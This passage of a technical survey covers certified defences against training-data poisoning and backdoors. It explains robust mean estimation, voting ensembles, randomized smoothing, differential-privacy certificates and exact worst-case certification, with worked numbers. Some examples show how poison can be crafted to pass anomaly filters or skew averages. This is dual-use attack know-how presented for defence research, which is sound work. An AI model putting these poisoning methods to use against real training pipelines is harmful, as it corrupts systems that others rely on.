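The method has two serious limits as a defence against ordinary poisoning. Its error bound doesn't shrink to zero as the poison disappears, so Li's guarantees are better when only 1% of the data is bad. It also guarantees almost nothing for classifiers. Charikar and colleagues derive a bound for logistic regression on normally distributed inputs and call it "essentially vacuous". It allows the loss to exceed the best possible by an amount on the order of 1/√α, which is never less than 1, whereas a classifier that ignores its input and always gives even odds has a loss of only 0.69.

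### Poison made of plausible points

Koh and colleagues cited section 1.3 of Steinhardt's thesis for their argument that even a perfect model of the clean data can't stop an attacker from skewing its averages. A numerical case shows how. Suppose the clean data have 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability density of a point depends only on its distance from the centre, and almost all clean points are about 100 units away. The attacker creates each poisoned point by setting every feature to

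0.6 + 0.8 × (a fresh random draw from the normal distribution)

The average squared value of a feature is then 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the same as for clean data. The poisoned points are therefore about 100 units from the centre, like clean points, and are just as probable under the perfect model. They all differ from one another, and most of their individual values are unremarkable. But if they make up 1% of the data, they raise the average of every feature by 0.006. Across 10,000 features, that moves the average point by a distance of 0.6. Bob's exhaustive search could guarantee an error of at most about a quarter of that, even with three times as much poison.

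Each poisoned point is about 60 units out along the diagonal, the direction in which all the features increase together. This distance doesn't make it stand out, because every clean point is about 100 units out in its own direction. Poisoned points are unusual only because they share a direction, and a model that scores points one at a time can't detect this.

The argument does not rule out defences that examine the whole dataset. In this example, the variance along the diagonal should be 1 and the poison adds about 36 to it, so with enough data Li's filter would detect the poison immediately.

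### What efficient algorithms may never achieve

Theorists have also asked how much accuracy a defender must give up to use a method that runs in a reasonable time. The table gives the error in the estimated mean when 1% of the data is poisoned, leaving out constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Possible with unlimited computing | Efficient methods known in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known covariance | 0.01 | 0.02 |
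| Bounded fourth moments, covariance unknown | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Variance of at most 1 in every direction | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For normally distributed data, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can close the gap. They study statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual data points and receive only averages of chosen functions over the data, to limited accuracy. Many standard techniques fit this description, including those based on variances and higher moments. The paper proves that no algorithm of this type can achieve an error essentially better than ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time. It also gives a slower algorithm that reaches an error proportional to ε, with a running time that nearly matches the lower bound.

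In practice this gap is small. The factor √log(1/ε) is about 2.1 when 1% of the data is bad, and only 3.7 when one point in a million is. The increase in the data needed can be larger. Suppose only k of the features have a nonzero mean, and the statistician doesn't know which. Without poison, the number of samples needed is proportional to k. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that robust statistical-query algorithms need a number that grows with k², so with 30 relevant features a defender may need about 30 times as much data.

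The gap for bounded fourth moments widens as the poison becomes rarer. When one point in 10,000 is bad, the error possible in principle is 0.001 and the efficient rate is 0.01. Statistical-query bounds can't explain this gap because they count only queries, and a statistical-query algorithm can reach the better rate with a modest number of them. Processing the answers takes exponential time in every known version of the algorithm.

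Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, give different evidence that √ε is hard to beat efficiently. They start from the small-set expansion problem, which roughly asks whether a network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. Many theorists believe it has no efficient solution. Existing methods for beating √ε depend on certifying that the data have bounded moments or are resilient, and Hopkins and Li show that an efficient way of doing this in general would also solve the small-set expansion problem. For resilience alone, they prove more broadly that any efficient algorithm that clearly beats √ε would solve a variant of the problem, but this variant is less standard, so the evidence is weaker.

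These results concern the hardest clean distributions that satisfy the assumptions. Some common types of data are easier, such as those with independent features and suitably bounded moments, because a short proof of the bounds exists and an algorithm can find it. Steinhardt and colleagues mention later work by Kothari and Steinhardt that gets arbitrarily close to an error proportional to ε for another broad class. The pessimistic row of the table doesn't apply to a defender whose data belong to such a class, but the defender has to justify the extra assumption.

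### The two theses and deep networks

Li's thesis includes programs that ran on genetic data, emails and images, but they depart from the algorithms in the proofs. In his thesis, Steinhardt uses a criterion to explain in a few lines why robust estimation is possible, but the general method takes exponential time. *Resilience* and *Learning from Untrusted Data* contain efficient algorithms with proofs but no experiments. Sever, which Diakonikolas and colleagues designed for standard machine-learning libraries and tested on real data, combines Li's and Steinhardt's work.

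Both approaches depend on properties of clean data that the defender can't observe directly. If Bob finds no sufficiently resilient set of the right size, either his assumption was wrong or there is more poison than he expected. Finding one doesn't prove that the clean set was resilient. However, as Bahng and Zhang explain, an algorithm that tolerates a fraction ε of poison also tolerates data from a distribution that differs from the assumed one by about that much. For example, a population that is normal except for 1% of its members can be treated as a normal population with 1% poison. A defender who also expects 1% of real poison then needs a guarantee for about 2%.

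Neither thesis gives a useful guarantee for deep neural networks. The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues requires convex losses, and it was vacuous even for a simple linear classifier. Li's backdoor filter runs on deep networks, but no theorem guarantees that it works.

In their April 2026 notes, Bahng and Zhang list several open problems. One is how to defend a network when the poison has distorted its internal representations. Another is how to measure the distance between examples. A third is whether anyone can train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, with a proof that it withstands an attacker who corrupts a small fraction of its data. Researchers know how to learn a single normal distribution with such a guarantee, but the distribution of natural images is far more complex.

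## Certificates from voting and added noise

The guarantees in the two theses depend on assumptions about the clean data that are hard to justify for deep networks. Voting needs no such assumptions. The defender trains many models on different parts of the data and returns their most common answer. A poisoned example may ruin every model trained on it but can't affect the others, so the proof only requires counting votes. The proof holds for any kind of model, even when the poison fits well, which was Koh and colleagues' worry.

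### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate for deep networks. Their method works as follows:

1. Use a fixed rule, known as a hash function, to calculate a number from each training example, and let that number assign the example to one part of the data. For images, the rule simply adds up the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part. Fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
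3. Show each new input to all the models and return the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash function must depend only on the example itself. If it used the example's position in the file, an attacker could change every model by inserting one example at the top, which would shift the others into different parts.

Suppose there are 250 models, of which 160 answer "cat", 60 answer "dog" and 30 give other answers. An inserted example changes one part of the data and therefore at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead by two. After 49 insertions the count is at worst 111 to 109, and "cat" still wins. After 50 it may be 110 to 110, and the result depends on the tie rule. Deletions count in the same way, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive any combination of up to 49 insertions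 and deletions. A replacement can change two votes, because the old and new examples may belong to different parts, so the certificate covers only 24 replacements.

The defender can publish the hash function, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned example changes one model's vote. The certified number of poisoned examples can never exceed half the number of models. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* describes a malware attack that got past a five-part ensemble, which could have had a guarantee against at most two added programs.

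The guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger does not work without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. Otherwise, even models trained on clean data could misclassify the input, regardless of its certificate.

### The cost of splitting the data

Using more models allows a larger certificate but leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

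| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among models trained on 20 images each can withstand 509 changes, or 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate was nine changes in 50,000 images, which covers only four replacements, since each replacement counts as two changes. Splitting CIFAR-10 further made the certificate smaller, because weaker models disagree more and the winner's lead shrinks. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on fewer than half of the test images, so certified accuracy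 could not reach 50%.

Training all 3,000 MNIST models takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and training the 50 CIFAR-10 models takes about 75 minutes. The loss of accuracy matters more than this modest computing time, since an ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 classifies well over 90% of images correctly.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, using only the labels from its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi first trained a network on the unlabelled images to extract features, and then trained 1,000 simple classifiers on those features with 50 labels each. On CIFAR-10 the vote was 89.0% accurate, and half of the test images had certificates against 392 flipped labels. This threat model suits a company that collects its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them, but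 not one that takes its photographs from the web.

Later work has tried to get stronger guarantees from the same voting scheme. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, according to a fixed pattern. Another approach drops the assumption that a single poisoned label is enough to change a model's vote. If every model in the cat example could withstand two flipped labels, the attacker would need three for each vote, or about 150 in total instead of 50. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand when the models are very wide neural networks. When the individual models were robust, ensembles with few parts got stronger guarantees than ensembles with a great many. Splitting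 the data into many parts may therefore lose robustness that the models already had.

### Votes over random samples

The defender can also draw the parts at random. In bagging, each model learns from a "bag" of k examples, drawn with replacement from the N in the training set. If an attacker replaces m examples, the chance that a bag contains at least one of them is

q = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

At worst, the attacker controls every model whose bag contains poison. If these models cast a share q of the votes, the attacker can move at most that share from the leading answer to the runner-up. This shrinks the lead by 2q, so the prediction is safe if the lead is more than 2q. Others had found this condition before Rose and Oprea derived it as a special case of their method.

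With bags of 100 examples and 0.1% poison, q, the chance that a bag contains any poison, is about 9.5%, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 19 percentage points. With 0.7% poison, q passes 50%, and even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. Smaller bags withstand more poison, but models trained on them learn less, which is the same trade-off as in partitioning.

Bagging is a form of randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first used against altered test inputs. In that setting, the defender adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote much. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) treats the training set as the input. The defender flips training labels at random,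 trains a classifier, and repeats this many times. For linear classifiers, the researchers could calculate the outcome of the vote without training the whole ensemble. According to Levine and Feizi, this method certified the median CIFAR-10 image against 175 flipped labels, while Levine and Feizi's own method certified it against 392.

*RAB* (2020) used smoothing to defend against backdoors. It adds normally distributed noise to every training image and to the test image, trains many models on different noisy copies of the whole training set, and combines their predictions by vote. Every model therefore trains on all the poisoned images, and the noise has to hide their combined effect.

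### Sampling and noise together

Rose and Oprea combine the two. Each model learns from a random bag, and the defender adds noise to the images in it, to the labels if necessary, and to the test image. Sampling leaves out most of the poison and noise hides much of the rest. For an attacker who can move each altered image by a distance of at most f, the vote share of any answer can shift by at most

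shift ≤ Σ P(s) × 2[Φ(f√s / 2σ) − ½], summed over s = 0, 1, …, k

Here P(s) is the binomial probability that a bag of k examples contains s altered ones, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root comes from Pythagoras' theorem, since changes to s separate images are perpendicular to each other.

Suppose an attacker alters 0.5% of the images, each by a distance of 1, and the defender uses bags of 100 images and noise with σ = 1.

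| Altered images in the bag | Probability | Largest shift for such bags | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 30.4% | 38% | 11.7 points |
| 2 | 7.6% | 52% | 3.9 points |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | about 62% | 0.9 points |

The total is about 16.5 points, so a lead of 33 points is enough. Bagging without noise would have to treat every bag containing an altered image as lost, so the shift could be 39 points and the winner would need a lead of 79.

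This sum becomes useless as the poison increases. With 2% poison and a trigger that also moves the test image by a distance of 1, it allows a shift of 59 points. Rose and Oprea therefore use a family of inequalities that suit lopsided votes better:

share after the attack ≤ β × share before + D(β)

The defender may choose any multiplier β. A similar binomial sum bounds D(β), which shrinks as β grows. In this example, D(10) is about 18 percentage points. If 1% of the models gave the wrong answer before the attack, at most about 10% + 18% = 28% can give it afterwards. With two classes, the right answer keeps its majority, even though 87% of the bags contain at least one altered image.

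### What Rose and Oprea could certify

The main comparison with RAB uses MNIST-17, which has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. In this clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct but may move each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1. At 2% poison, or 260 images, the new method keeps a certified accuracy of over 45%, while RAB certifies nothing beyond 0.5% poison. The 260 changes of length 1 combine to a Euclidean distance of about 16, so RAB would need noise on that scale in pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, which would make the digits unreadable. The comparison isn't entirely even, because RAB's own threat model limits the total change and lets the attacker spread it over the whole training set.

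The certified accuracy of 45% is much better than zero but still low for a task with two classes. A classifier that always answers "1" is unaffected by poisoning and is right on about 52% of the MNIST-17 test images. A certified accuracy is informative only alongside the accuracy on clean data and the accuracy of the best constant answer.

The limit on distance is also tight. A trigger that turns nine black pixels white moves an image by 3, which is three times this attacker's limit. In MNIST tests without a trigger, the benefit of adding noise nearly vanished when the attacker could move each image by 2. Against an attacker who writes entire examples, the method offers no more than plain bagging.

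CIFAR-10 remains much harder. In one test, the attacker could move each poisoned image by 0.5 and also change its label. With 0.05% poison, or 25 images, plain bagging had a certified accuracy of 14.7%, compared with 10% for always giving the same answer. Adding noise to images and labels did not improve on bagging on either ten-class dataset. In the backdoor test on CIFAR-10, RAB certified 18.4% of the images at the smallest budget and none at the largest.

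Label noise helped on the two-class tasks. On MNIST-17, with heavy noise in both images and labels, some certificates extended to 3.5% poison. Label noise does more harm on harder tasks because a wrong label makes the whole example misleading, while a noisy image still contains many informative pixels.

Plain bagging was always more accurate than the noisy versions when there was no poison. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, clean the training images with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, which can remove noise from pictures. They give a certificate for clean-label attacks that change each poisoned image by a limited amount. A defender who uses this method must also trust the data used to train the diffusion model.

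The other main drawback is the number of models, which was 10,000 for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. The 0.1% limit on the risk of error in the estimated vote covers all 10,000 test images and ten classes at once, so even if all 1,000 CIFAR-10 models agree, the defender can conclude only that at least about 98% of all possible models would. Every new input also has to pass through the whole ensemble, which is a continuing computational burden for a busy spam filter.

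### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy leads to a similar guarantee from a different starting point. It is a property of training procedures that involve randomness, and its purpose is to stop anyone from working out whether a particular person's record was in the data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any outcome, it requires that

P(outcome from D) ≤ A × P(outcome from D′) + δ

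where A is slightly more than 1 and δ is very small. If one record can hardly change the probabilities, neither can one poisoned record.

The simplest certificate applies this inequality once for each poisoned record. Suppose A = 1.1, δ is negligible, and a two-class model trained on clean data misclassifies a certain input in 10% of training runs. Adding 16 poisoned records can raise that error rate to at most 10% × 1.1^16, or 46%, so a majority vote over many runs would still be right. With 17, the error rate could pass 50%. The bound grows exponentially with the number of poisoned records, so it quickly becomes too weak to guarantee the result of the vote.

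A single pair of values for A and δ also describes a training procedure only loosely. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, instead calculate the smallest possible δ for every A and use the values that give the strongest result for each prediction. This is closely related to Rose and Oprea's choice of β, and both methods use the same mathematical measure. Saxena and colleagues also handle additions and deletions separately. Checking every combination, such as three additions and two deletions, gives a stronger certificate than treating all five changes alike.

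One of their applications is DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which limits the influence of each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. The defender can combine existing privacy calculations for DP-SGD with noise on the test input to cover backdoors. Because DP-SGD adds its noise during training, the certificate applies to poison of any shape, not just small changes in each image. However, the guarantee still concerns a vote over the randomness in training, so the defender must train repeatedly to estimate it.

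The same calculation adds test-time noise to partition aggregation. If the poison reaches r of k parts, and the trigger alone can shift the noisy vote of a clean ensemble by at most t, the total shift is at most

r/k + (1 − r/k) × t

If the poison reaches 20 of 250 parts, the trigger moves the test image by 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then t is about 0.20 and the total shift is at most 26 points. This version takes less computation than bagging because the defender trains the 250 models once and reuses them for every input.

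### The lethal dose conjecture

The certificates for CIFAR-10 may be small because the methods are weak, or because no defence could do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a limit on every defence: if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, then a defence with N training examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples.

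With N = 50,000, a task that takes 100 clean examples to learn would tolerate around 500 poisoned ones. A task that takes 1,000 would tolerate around 50, and one that takes 10,000 around 5. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the conjecture leaves out a constant factor.

The reasoning is that a learner needs about n examples to understand the task. Once N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random selection of n contains one poisoned example on average. The conjecture applies to each input separately because some are easier to classify than others. A handwritten 1 is hard to confuse with another digit, so a classifier should tolerate more poisoned examples when classifying a 1 than when classifying an 8.

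Wang and colleagues prove the rule for three idealised tasks, in each case for learners that meet a reasonable condition, such as treating all the labels alike:

- **Naming known groups.** The learner can already tell which inputs belong together and only has to find the label for each group. With k groups, learning takes about k examples, and poisoning a fraction of about 1/k defeats any defence.
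- **Pure memorisation.** There are m possible inputs, and the label of one says nothing about the others. Learning takes about m examples, and the fatal fraction is about 1/m.
- **Normally distributed classes.** Each class forms a round cloud of points, and the learner has to find which centre is closest to a new input.

They also offer a more general argument. Suppose two possible populations call for different answers, and the largest difference in the probability they give to any event is 1%. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 100 examples. An attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing 1% of the data on average, or 500 examples out of 50,000.

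This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because some pairs of populations take far more than the minimum number of examples to tell apart. For example, deciding with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time takes about 4,100 tosses. The rule then suggests that 50,000 tosses can tolerate about 12 poisoned ones. But 50,000 clean tosses of the 51% coin would show about 1,000 more heads than tails, and an attacker would have to reverse about 500 results to cancel that lead. The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic when labels are very noisy. It is more plausible for tasks such as recognising digits, where nearly every example has one clear answer.

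If the conjecture holds, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model uses the most data-efficient learner available. The defender can give n examples to each of N/n models and withstand changes to nearly half of the models. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on altered copies of their images, a common way to get more out of a small dataset. They doubled the certified robustness of partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. Doubling Levine and Feizi's median of nine changes would still cover only 18 changes in 50,000 images.

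The results for flipped labels fit the same pattern. Once the CIFAR-10 models had good features, each needed only 50 labels, and the median certificate rose to 392 flipped labels. On MNIST-17, the features separate the two digits so well that the labels are needed for little more than showing which group is which digit. A specialised version of Levine and Feizi's method certified 95.5% of the MNIST-17 test images against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007 (46%).

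Collecting more data helps only against an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples. If the training set grows from 50,000 to 5 million and the task still takes 1,000 examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples that can be tolerated rises from about 50 to about 5,000, but this is still about 0.1% of the data. An attacker who supplies 1% of the data would still exceed the limit by a factor of about ten.

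## Certificates from bounding the training run

A defender who wants to deploy a single model, instead of a vote among hundreds, has to work out how far poisoned data could alter its training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published the first certificate of this kind in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Their certificate covers a defender who filters out anomalous examples and then trains a linear classifier on the rest.

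### The most that filtered poison can do

The proof extends the small guarantee for the 0-1 loss to the penalties that practitioners actually minimise. Suppose the attacker adds poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean data, and all of it passes the filter. Training returns the model with the lowest total loss on the combined data, so its total can't exceed that of any other model θ. Since losses are never negative, it follows that

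average clean loss of the trained model ≤ C(θ) + ε × W(θ)

Here C(θ) is the average loss of θ on the clean data, and W(θ) is its highest loss on any point that the filter lets through. With the 0-1 loss, W(θ) is at most 1, which gives the earlier limit.

Any θ gives a valid bound, so the defender looks for the θ that gives the smallest one. Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, and no point that passes the filter has a loss above 2. With 3% poison, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, so the trained model misclassifies at most 11% of the clean data, whatever the attacker adds. If the filter let through points with a loss of 40, the bound would be 1.25, which is vacuous. For convex losses, the bound is convex in θ, and a computer can find the best θ efficiently if it can also find the highest-loss point that passes the filter.

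The search for θ also produces a candidate attack. At each step, the program finds the permissible point with the highest loss under the current θ, adds it to the attack, and adjusts θ to lower the bound. If training on the attack points raises the loss close to the bound, the bound is nearly as low as it can be and the attack is nearly the worst possible. If a large gap remains, the bound is loose or the attack is weak.

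To turn this into a statement about test error, the defender needs several assumptions:

- The attacker only adds examples.
- The filter's limits don't depend on the poison.
- Training finds the model with the lowest loss.
- The clean data are numerous enough to represent the test inputs.
- The clean examples that the filter deletes would not have changed the model much.

This method certified defences with fixed filters on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, but not on the Enron emails or the IMDB film reviews. On IMDB, the attack that came with the bound raised test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, so no method could have given that defence a good certificate there.

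A real defender usually calculates the filter's limits from data that include the poison, which breaks the second assumption. If the classes are the same size and the attacker puts all the poison in one of them, poison equal to 30% of the clean data makes up three-eighths of that class. That is enough to move the class average a long way, and the filter's limits move with it. An attack used this effect to raise the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 percentage points. The researchers extended the bound to filters that the poison can shift, but the extended bound guarantees less protection because the attacker has more freedom.

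### An interval for every parameter

The 2017 bound relies on training reaching the lowest possible loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead derives its bound by following the training step by step.

Networks usually learn from one batch of examples at a time. At each step, the program averages the gradients of the examples in the batch and moves every parameter a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Abstract Gradient Training carries an interval for each parameter through this process:

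1. Start each parameter at a fixed value, which is an interval of zero width.
2. For each example in the next batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient it could have if the parameters lay anywhere in their intervals.
3. Allow for the attacker. If the attacker can replace n examples, the highest possible average comes from dropping the n lowest gradients and adding n of the largest size the training procedure permits. The lowest possible average comes from doing the reverse.
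4. Widen or shift each interval so that it contains every value the parameter could take after this step, and go on to the next batch.

The final intervals contain every model the attacker could have produced. To certify a prediction, the defender calculates the range of scores each class could get from any model within the intervals. If the winning class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

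An attacker who can invent examples could give them enormous gradients, so step 3 needs a limit. The defender therefore clips every gradient to a maximum size κ, and must do the same in the real training run. Replacing ten examples in a batch of 1,000 can then shift the average gradient by at most 0.02κ.

### Why the intervals widen

A model with one parameter illustrates what goes wrong. The model predicts the same number θ for every input, and its loss on an example labelled y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y. Each batch has ten examples, all labelled 1, and the attacker may change one label in each batch by up to 1, so the average label lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5.

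| Step | Values the attacker can really reach | Interval calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.64 to 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.84 to 1.03 | 0.53 to 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −4.67 to 6.67 |

In the second step, the gradient lies between 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65 and 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35. The method calculates the highest new value of θ by subtracting half of the lowest gradient, −0.65, from the highest old value, 0.55, which gives 0.875. But that gradient only occurs when θ is 0.45, and no real training run has θ at both 0.45 and 0.55 at once. A run that starts high gets pulled back towards the labels. The calculation leaves out this correction, so the width it gives grows by half at every step, plus the 0.1 that the new poison adds, while the true range never becomes wider than 0.2.

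The result is still sound because the interval always contains the true range. If only one label in every 100 were altered, the intervals would be a tenth as wide, so large batches help. Using fewer training steps also helps.

The bounds for models with many parameters lose precision in two further ways. The method chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose the same n for all of them. It also gives the attacker the full budget in every batch, because an attacker with ten poisoned examples could put all ten in any one batch.

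### What the intervals can certify

Sosnin and colleagues measured the loss of precision on a problem small enough to check by brute force. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points for 14 steps and let the attacker flip one label. The table gives the combined width of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
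| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact calculation, one step at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact calculation of the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The intervals in the last row can't be narrower, because each endpoint is the result of some label flip. The intervals from simple arithmetic were 22 times wider. Computing each step exactly removed less than half of the excess width, since most of it comes from discarding, between steps, how the parameters depend on one another.

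The simple version was more useful on larger datasets. It gave a meaningful limit on the error of a network with one hidden layer that predicts household electricity use, trained in batches of 10,000, even when the attacker could alter every example by a limited amount. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster but made the guarantee weaken sooner.

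In another test, the researchers took a network that already worked on retinal scans and retrained its last layer on scans of a rare condition, some of which an attacker might have mislabelled. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 scans in each batch. Below that level, retraining on the untrusted scans is guaranteed not to make the network less accurate on the test data. The same network had little protection against backdoors. Even with no poison in the training data, a change of 0.009 to each pixel of a test image pushed certified accuracy below 50% on this two-class task.

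Multi-class problems are harder because their usual loss function is difficult to enclose in tight intervals. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method took only a few seconds, but a 3,000-model ensemble gave a stronger guarantee at every budget tested. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the intervals can become too wide to guarantee anything within a few training steps, especially with many classes.

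The method gives its tightest bounds when the only allowed change is to delete examples. A defender needs to cover this case if an attacker may already have added poison. The calculation usually adds less than twice the time of ordinary training, so a defender could repeat it every time they retrain a spam filter.

### Solving for the exact worst case

Another approach is to search for the worst possible model instead of enclosing all of them. In a 2026 paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues write the attack, the training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker has altered it. Other variables represent the altered values and the gradients and parameters at every step, and equations relate them exactly as training does. The goal is to maximise the number of test errors.

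This is a mixed-integer program, a type of problem with both whole-number and continuous variables. Any set of values that satisfies all the equations is a real attack, so it shows that at least that much damage is possible. To get an upper limit, a solver relaxes some of the conditions, for instance by letting a training example count as 40% altered. The relaxed problem is easier, and its maximum (the dual bound) can't be lower than the true maximum, so it serves as a certificate. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as "example 17 is altered" and "example 17 is not altered", and calculates a tighter limit for each.

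Suppose there are 40 test points, and the solver has found an attack that causes 9 errors and proved that none can cause more than 14. The worst-case accuracy is then between 65% and 77.5%, and the defender can already rely on the lower figure. When the two error counts are equal, the attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact.

The researchers sped up both the search for attacks and the calculation of the certificate. A separate program starts from the best attack found so far, swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones, and retrains many candidates at once on a graphics processor. For very small budgets, up to about four flipped labels, it can try every possibility. To tighten the certificate, the researchers first solve smaller problems that bound how far the model's scores on the test data can move. On the Iris flower data, these bounds improved the certificate but barely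 improved the attacks, while the separate search greatly shortened the time needed to prove the best attack optimal.

All the models were linear, and the datasets had between 80 and 320 training points:

| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | 9 |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | 89 | 10 |

On Halfmoons, the solver couldn't prove optimality within an hour for budgets of six or more flipped labels, but it still returned a valid certificate. The researchers attribute the 0% certified accuracy of earlier incomplete methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, to the small datasets. One poisoned example makes up 5% of a batch of 20, the size used for Iris, but only 0.01% of a batch of 10,000. The two approaches therefore have opposite strengths, and neither yet gives tight guarantees for an ordinary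 deep network trained from scratch.

An exact answer can also show how an attack works. On the diabetes data, the attacker could change 50 of the 320 labels by up to 0.5 and wanted to keep the training loss high. The optimal attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

### The cost of completeness

For a neural network, the number of yes-or-no variables in the problem is roughly the number of neurons times the batch size times the number of training steps. A network with 50 neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about five million. In the worst case, each additional variable doubles the number of combinations to check, although a good solver can rule out most of them in groups.

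Some of this difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the method. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who changes training labels to alter one prediction. They prove that computing how many label changes a dataset can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so no efficient exact method is known. They calculate lower and upper bounds instead.

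A defender can avoid this result by choosing a learner whose response to poison is easier to predict. When a neural network is extremely wide, its predictions after training depend on a fixed table of similarities between examples, known as the neural tangent kernel. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses this property. With strong enough regularization, every training example has the same weight, and the prediction is a vote in which each label counts in proportion to its example's similarity to the test input.

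Suppose six training examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and −4 to a prediction. The total is 10, and the prediction changes if the total becomes negative. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the attacker should start with the largest. Flipping the 4 reduces the total to 2, and flipping a 3 as well brings it to −4. No single flip can change the prediction, but some pairs can. Sorting the contributions is enough to find the exact minimum number of flips, even with 50,000 examples.

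On CIFAR-10, this method certified some test images against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified none beyond 500. A single model trained on all the data also had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

The result has limited generality. The network that learned CIFAR-10 had no non-linear step, so it was in effect a linear classifier. It also relied on features learned from the unlabelled images, as Levine and Feizi's defence against flipped labels does. The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network of width w, the possible difference in output is proportional to ln(w)/√w. That expression is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, but the constant it is multiplied by is unspecified.

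### The seed and the order of the data

Abstract Gradient Training and the mixed-integer method both need a fixed random seed and assume that the attack doesn't change settings such as the learning rate. The defender controls the seed and the settings, but has to make sure that the poison can't influence them. For example, a defender who picks the learning rate that works best on the collected data has let the attacker affect that choice.

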